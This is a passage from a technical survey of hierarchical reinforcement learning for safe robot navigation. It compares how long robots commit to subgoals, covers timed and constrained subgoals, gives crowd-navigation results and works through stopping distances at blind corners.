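| 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | (4, −1.5) | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | (3.5, 0) | (4, −0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 |

At the start, the subgoal is 4 metres from the pedestrian, so a cost model that considers only present positions would accept it. A check of the pedestrian's predicted position at the end of the interval would accept it too, because the pedestrian should be a metre past the subgoal by then. The danger is during the interval, when the pedestrian should pass the subgoal.

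With k = 5, the subgoal policy can choose a new subgoal after 2.5 seconds. It can set the subgoal at the robot's current position, so that the robot waits for one interval while the pedestrian passes 1.5 metres away. The robot then continues and reaches (4, 0) after 6.5 seconds instead of 4.

A policy that observes the pedestrian's velocity could predict the collision at the start, but predictions become less accurate with time, and they are useless if the pedestrian turns round. An error of 0.3 metres per second in the estimated speed puts the predicted position off by 0.3 metres after one second and by 1.2 metres after four, which is more than the hazard zone's radius of 0.8 metres.

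### Long and short intervals

Shortening the interval has drawbacks. With k = 2, the robot covers only a metre per subgoal, so it needs four subgoals instead of one to reach C on the wall map. A 1,000-step episode then contains 500 high-level decisions instead of 100, and the subgoal policy has to learn more of the detour itself. The robot also loses some of the steady movement in one direction that makes exploration effective.

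With k = 10, though, a pedestrian who turns towards the robot just after a decision can get 10 metres closer before the next one, because the robot and the pedestrian each move 5 metres in that time. With k = 2, the pedestrian can get only 2 metres closer. A controller that reacts at every step can partly compensate for the delay between decisions. *OASIS* uses such a controller and sets a new subgoal at least every 0.4 seconds.

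### What commitment costs in a corridor

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an agent loses by committing to subgoals on a small grid. A decision process is semi-Markov when its decisions last for varying lengths of time. A block of obstacles fills the middle of the grid, so the agent must take a corridor on the left or the right. It starts at (4, 0), near the right-hand side, and must reach (0, 8), the top left corner. Every subgoal is a cell exactly five moves away.

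An agent that reaches the bottom of either corridor has a 50% chance of making an extra jump, which takes it to (0, 2) in the left corridor or to (5, 8), the top of the right corridor.

Suppose the agent goes left with (0, 1) as its first subgoal but overshoots by jumping to (0, 2). A committed agent steps back down to (0, 1) before it goes on, so the journey takes 12 moves with or without the jump. An agent that chooses its subgoal again at every step carries on upwards from (0, 2). It needs 10 moves with the jump and 12 without it, so its average is 11.

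The right-hand route is longer, and a committed agent that jumps to the top must walk back down to its subgoal at (5, 4). An agent that can choose again does much better there. If the jump fails, it takes one step up the corridor and one step back, which gives it another 50% chance of jumping. It needs one retry on average, so the expected total is eight moves: one to the corridor, two for retries and five along the top.

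| Subgoal policy | Keeps each subgoal to the end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for commitment (left) | 12 moves | 11 moves |
| Trained for choosing again (right) | 14 moves | 8 moves |

Changing only how the agent runs saves one move, and retraining the subgoal policy to match saves three more. Liu and Jing call the one-move loss execution suboptimality and the three-move loss policy suboptimality. They prove that in a two-level hierarchy, choosing the subgoal again at every step never reduces the expected return if the subgoal policy was optimal for its original way of running, because the old subgoal is still available and the agent abandons it only for a better one.

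This theorem concerns reward. The grid has no hazards, and the jumps can only help. If the return leaves out safety cost, an agent that chooses again might reach its goal sooner by passing closer to people. The theorem also assumes accurate values, and Liu and Jing warn that the change can do harm when the subgoal policy is still far from optimal.

### Committing in training but not in use

The simpler of their remedies, ESIF, trains the agent in the usual way, then lets it choose its subgoal again at every step after training. They tested it on HAC, the agent that penalises subgoals its controller fails to reach. In one version of the task, a four-legged robot had a 10% chance every ten steps of being moved to a random place on the map. ESIF raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, averaged over ten training runs. Without these random moves, the gain was about 2 percentage points in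 two ant tasks and 3 with a robot arm, mostly less than the variation between runs. So the benefit came mainly from reacting to unexpected changes, although a pedestrian stepping out is a much smaller change than being moved across the map.

The other remedy, PSIF, also changes what the subgoal policy learns. Its one-stage version still commits while it gathers experience, but updates the value of a choice as though the agent could choose again after one step:

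V(s, ω) ← R + γ max V(s′, ω′)

Here ω is the current choice, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all choices ω′ available in s′. A two-stage version first trains the lower level with commitment, then freezes it and retrains the upper level without commitment.

In a grid of four rooms, where a third of the agent's moves went to a random neighbouring cell, a standard agent with eight options took 28.9 steps to reach its goal. Choosing an option again at every step cut this to 23.4, and the one-stage version of PSIF cut it to 16.8. An agent that did so from the start of training, choosing again at every step, learned less well. Liu and Jing explain that constant interruptions leave the lower level with fragments of journeys to learn from, many of which belong to another option.

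Neither remedy works for every agent described earlier. HAC ends an attempt when the robot reaches its subgoal, but HRAC and ITES keep each subgoal for a fixed k steps, and their critics estimate only the value of a complete interval. Liu and Jing state that ESIF does not apply directly to such agents. They suggest adding the elapsed time to the subgoal so that the critic can learn the subgoal's value partway through an interval, for example with three steps left.

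A less drastic rule would keep the subgoal until something important changes, such as a sudden rise in the cost critic's estimate for it. The agent would still move steadily across an empty floor but could correct its course in front of a pedestrian. Liu and Jing leave it to future work to learn when to interrupt a subgoal.

### Subgoals with an arrival time

Another way to deal with moving obstacles is to specify when the robot should arrive. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) introduces HiTS, in which the upper level picks a position and the number of steps after which the robot should be there. The controller keeps this subgoal until the time runs out, then gets a reward of 1 if the robot is at the position and 0 otherwise. The upper level then chooses a new subgoal whether or not the robot succeeded.

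Giving each subgoal a fixed arrival time solves a problem that arises during training. Suppose an agent has learned to step onto a moving platform by first reaching a certain subgoal. As its controller gets faster, the agent reaches that subgoal earlier, when the platform is somewhere else, and the old solution stops working. Relabelling the subgoal doesn't help, because the recorded platform position is still the one from the old arrival time. With a fixed arrival time, the platform is in the same place when the agent reaches the subgoal, however fast the controller has become.

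Gürtler and colleagues prove that this makes the upper level's training data consistent over time, as long as the robot does not influence the moving objects. A platform or a train fits that assumption. Pedestrians often don't, because they slow down or step aside for a robot. The proof still applies between such encounters, and the upper level can learn to place its subgoals around these encounters.

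They compared HiTS with HAC on three tasks that depend on timing:

- In Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment to use it later. HiTS succeeded in about 86% of attempts and HAC in about 40%. Giving HAC the time as an extra part of its subgoals made it worse, because it went on pursuing subgoals whose time had already passed.
- In Drawbridge, a ship that cannot brake has to wait before it unfurls its sails, or it hits the bridge before it opens. HiTS learned to wait. HAC's controller had learned to reach every subgoal as fast as possible, so HAC could not reproduce the delay.
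- In Tennis2D, a robot arm returns a ball to a target area. HiTS reached a success rate of about 40% after 20 million steps, while HAC's performance declined after about 1.5 million as its controller got faster.

HiTS's results on Platforms and Tennis2D varied widely between training runs. None of the tasks has a cost limit, so the results show better timing rather than safer behaviour.

In the example with the pedestrian, the upper level could set a subgoal of being at (4, 0) after 6 seconds. A robot that drives there at a steady 0.67 metres per second stays at least 1.1 metres from the pedestrian. But the controller's reward depends only on where the robot is at the end, so a controller that rushes to (4, 0) in 4 seconds and waits there gets the same reward but collides. A subgoal with an arrival time therefore still needs a safe controller, just as a subgoal with only a safe position does.

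HiTS also cannot correct a subgoal before its time runs out. But unlike methods with a fixed k, it can choose short times when precision matters and long ones when it doesn't. In Tennis2D, it used more subgoals around the moment the racket hit the ball.

### Choosing subgoals in a crowd

Designers of navigation systems for crowds usually rely on a controller that reacts at every step, and use the subgoal to steer it away from situations it cannot handle. Brito and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to recommend subgoals to a model predictive controller among pedestrians, the same division of labour as in *OASIS*. Liu and colleagues (2025) add a mask that removes goals that are out of reach or would make the controller's optimisation infeasible. The mask relies on predicted pedestrian motion, so a goal that passes may become infeasible a second later.

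Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation*, also use a mask, and they vary how soon the robot changes subgoals. The robot has no map of the building, only a laser scanner with a range of 6 metres. The subgoal policy divides the area around the robot into 225 sectors and can choose only sectors that the scanner has shown to be free.

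The robot gets a new subgoal when it comes within a certain distance of the old one. That distance is

0.25C + 0.25 metres, but at least 0.5 and at most 2

where C is a measure of congestion that grows as the scanner's readings get shorter. If every reading is 6 metres, C is about 0.6 and the robot changes subgoals at 0.5 metres. If every reading is 1 metre, C is about 1.6 and the distance is 0.65 metres. Even with everything at the scanner's minimum range of 0.3 metres, it is only about 1.3 metres.

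The rule therefore makes the robot choose again slightly earlier in a crowd. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' warning that too large a distance in crowded places can make the robot freeze or wander. The rule also does not respond directly to a person who steps onto a subgoal several metres away. A separate timeout replaces the subgoal after 30 seconds without enough movement. This can free a stuck robot but is far too slow to prevent a collision, since a pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 36 metres in that time.

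In a simulated restaurant with 23 pedestrians, the results depended heavily on how fast people walked:

| Pedestrian speed | Reached the goal | Reached it without a collision | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 m/s | 97% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 1.2 m/s | 95% | 78% | 0.75 |

A collision does not end a run, so the success rate alone does not reflect most of the danger. At ordinary walking speed, more than a fifth of runs either had a collision or did not reach the goal. Gao and colleagues had trained the system for static scenes and did not adjust it for this test. They did not test the controller alone in the restaurant, or the full system without the congestion rule, so the figures do not show how much the subgoals or the rule contributed.

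Their static tests do include the controller alone, trained with constrained policy optimisation. In an office with narrow passages, adding subgoals raised the share of collision-free successes from 42% to 83%. In a home where the controller alone never reached the goal, the full system reached it in 97% of runs and did so without a collision in 92% of runs. These results are some of the clearest evidence that subgoals can free a robot from a dead end. The reward may be part of the reason. It measures progress along the shortest route through the training map instead of in a straight line, so a detour through a doorway counts as progress from the first step.

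A physical robot also reached its goals in 40 static tests and avoided moving obstacles in a further trial, at speeds of up to 0.22 metres per second. For physical use, Gao and colleagues added a simple safety filter that suppresses speed commands leading to collisions with pedestrians, so the absence of collisions is partly due to this filter.

For road traffic, Lee and colleagues' imagination-augmented hierarchical reinforcement learning (IAHRL) gives a car a set of low-level driving options. Each option predicts the path the car would follow, and the upper level compares these paths with the surrounding traffic before choosing, so its decision accounts for interactions with other road users. But the options are designed by hand, so the car cannot choose a manoeuvre that the designers left out, such as an unusual way round a blocked lane.

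### A place to reach and places to avoid

A subgoal can also state what the robot must avoid on the way. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, a method for following instructions written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time. An instruction might be to stay out of the yellow zones until the robot has reached a blue one. GenZ-LTL turns each instruction into a sequence of subgoals, each with one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid, and the policy pursues them one at a time.

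For each pair, the agent learns one value that estimates the reward for reaching the target and another that estimates the worst violation at any point along the way. The constraint on the worst violation permits no steps in a forbidden zone, whereas a limit on total cost would permit a few. In practice, a learned multiplier with a separate value for each state enforces the constraint, so violations can still occur.

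Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that senses randomly placed coloured zones. On their four hardest finite tasks, the method succeeded in 98% of runs and violated the instruction in 1%. DeepLTL, the strongest earlier method on these tasks, succeeded in 87% and violated it in 3%. On a much longer task, which required the robot to keep visiting blue and green zones and never enter yellow or magenta ones, the violation rate was 7% for Guo and colleagues' method and 39% for DeepLTL.

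The agent cannot tell beforehand whether a subgoal is possible, so GenZ-LTL sets a time limit based on the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. When the limit passes, the agent switches to the best remaining alternative. In one test, the instruction allowed the robot to reach either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone, but no blue and green zones overlapped. Earlier methods tended to get stuck, while GenZ-LTL gave up on the impossible target and went to the magenta zone. Because the robot avoided the same forbidden zones during the failed attempt, switching did not break the instruction.

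The zones stay still during each run, so these results don't show how well GenZ-LTL would avoid people. With moving obstacles, its timeout would also need to let the agent return to a subgoal it has given up. GenZ-LTL reports failure once it has tried every alternative, but a doorway blocked by a person may be clear a minute later.

### Places the sensors have not seen

A cost model can use the robot's sensor readings to assess an obstacle in view. For a place around a corner, it must rely on the general look of the surroundings and what it learned about similar places. In the ant maze, the robot did not sense obstacles at all, so the model had to rely on what it had learned even for the walls. Guo and colleagues make the same point about goals, noting that a robot with sensors only for blue zones cannot learn to find green ones that change position.

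Suppose one blind corner in 50 has a person behind it. A model trained on corners in those proportions should rate each one about 98% safe, which is correct on average but wrong whenever someone is there. A robot that turned 100 such corners without slowing down would have about an 87% chance of meeting at least one person. In a busy hospital, people could be behind corners much more often than in the training data, and the model's score would not reflect the difference.

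Training several cost models and comparing their estimates would not solve the problem. Their estimates may differ for an unfamiliar kind of place, which is a useful warning. But if all the models were trained on many ordinary corners, they will all give 98% for this one, because the training data doesn't contain the missing information, which is about the building itself.

The agent therefore needs to know which places it has seen and how safe they are likely to be. Gao and colleagues' map labels areas as free, occupied or unexplored, and the mask excludes the last two. On the wall map, a robot at the start could not choose B, because B is hidden behind the wall. It could choose C, and from there it would clearly see D, but not yet the final goal. Moving to (3.6, 3) would bring the goal into view as well.

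This rule works only if the agent values a subgoal for the view it provides. If the agent earns reward only for getting closer to the goal, it may stay in front of the wall, since no place it can see is closer. Waiting doesn't help, because the wall will still block the view. A sensible policy would count a better view as progress and keep the agent well away from corners so that it sees around them sooner.

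Even when its subgoal is on visible floor, the robot could hit someone who steps out from behind the wall, so its speed has to allow for that. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2.8 m/s², as in *OASIS*, takes about 0.36 seconds to stop and travels 18 centimetres. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second covers 43 centimetres. If the robot also needs 0.1 seconds to react, the two get about 83 centimetres closer before it stops. If a person could appear nearer than that, the robot should slow down before it reaches the corner.
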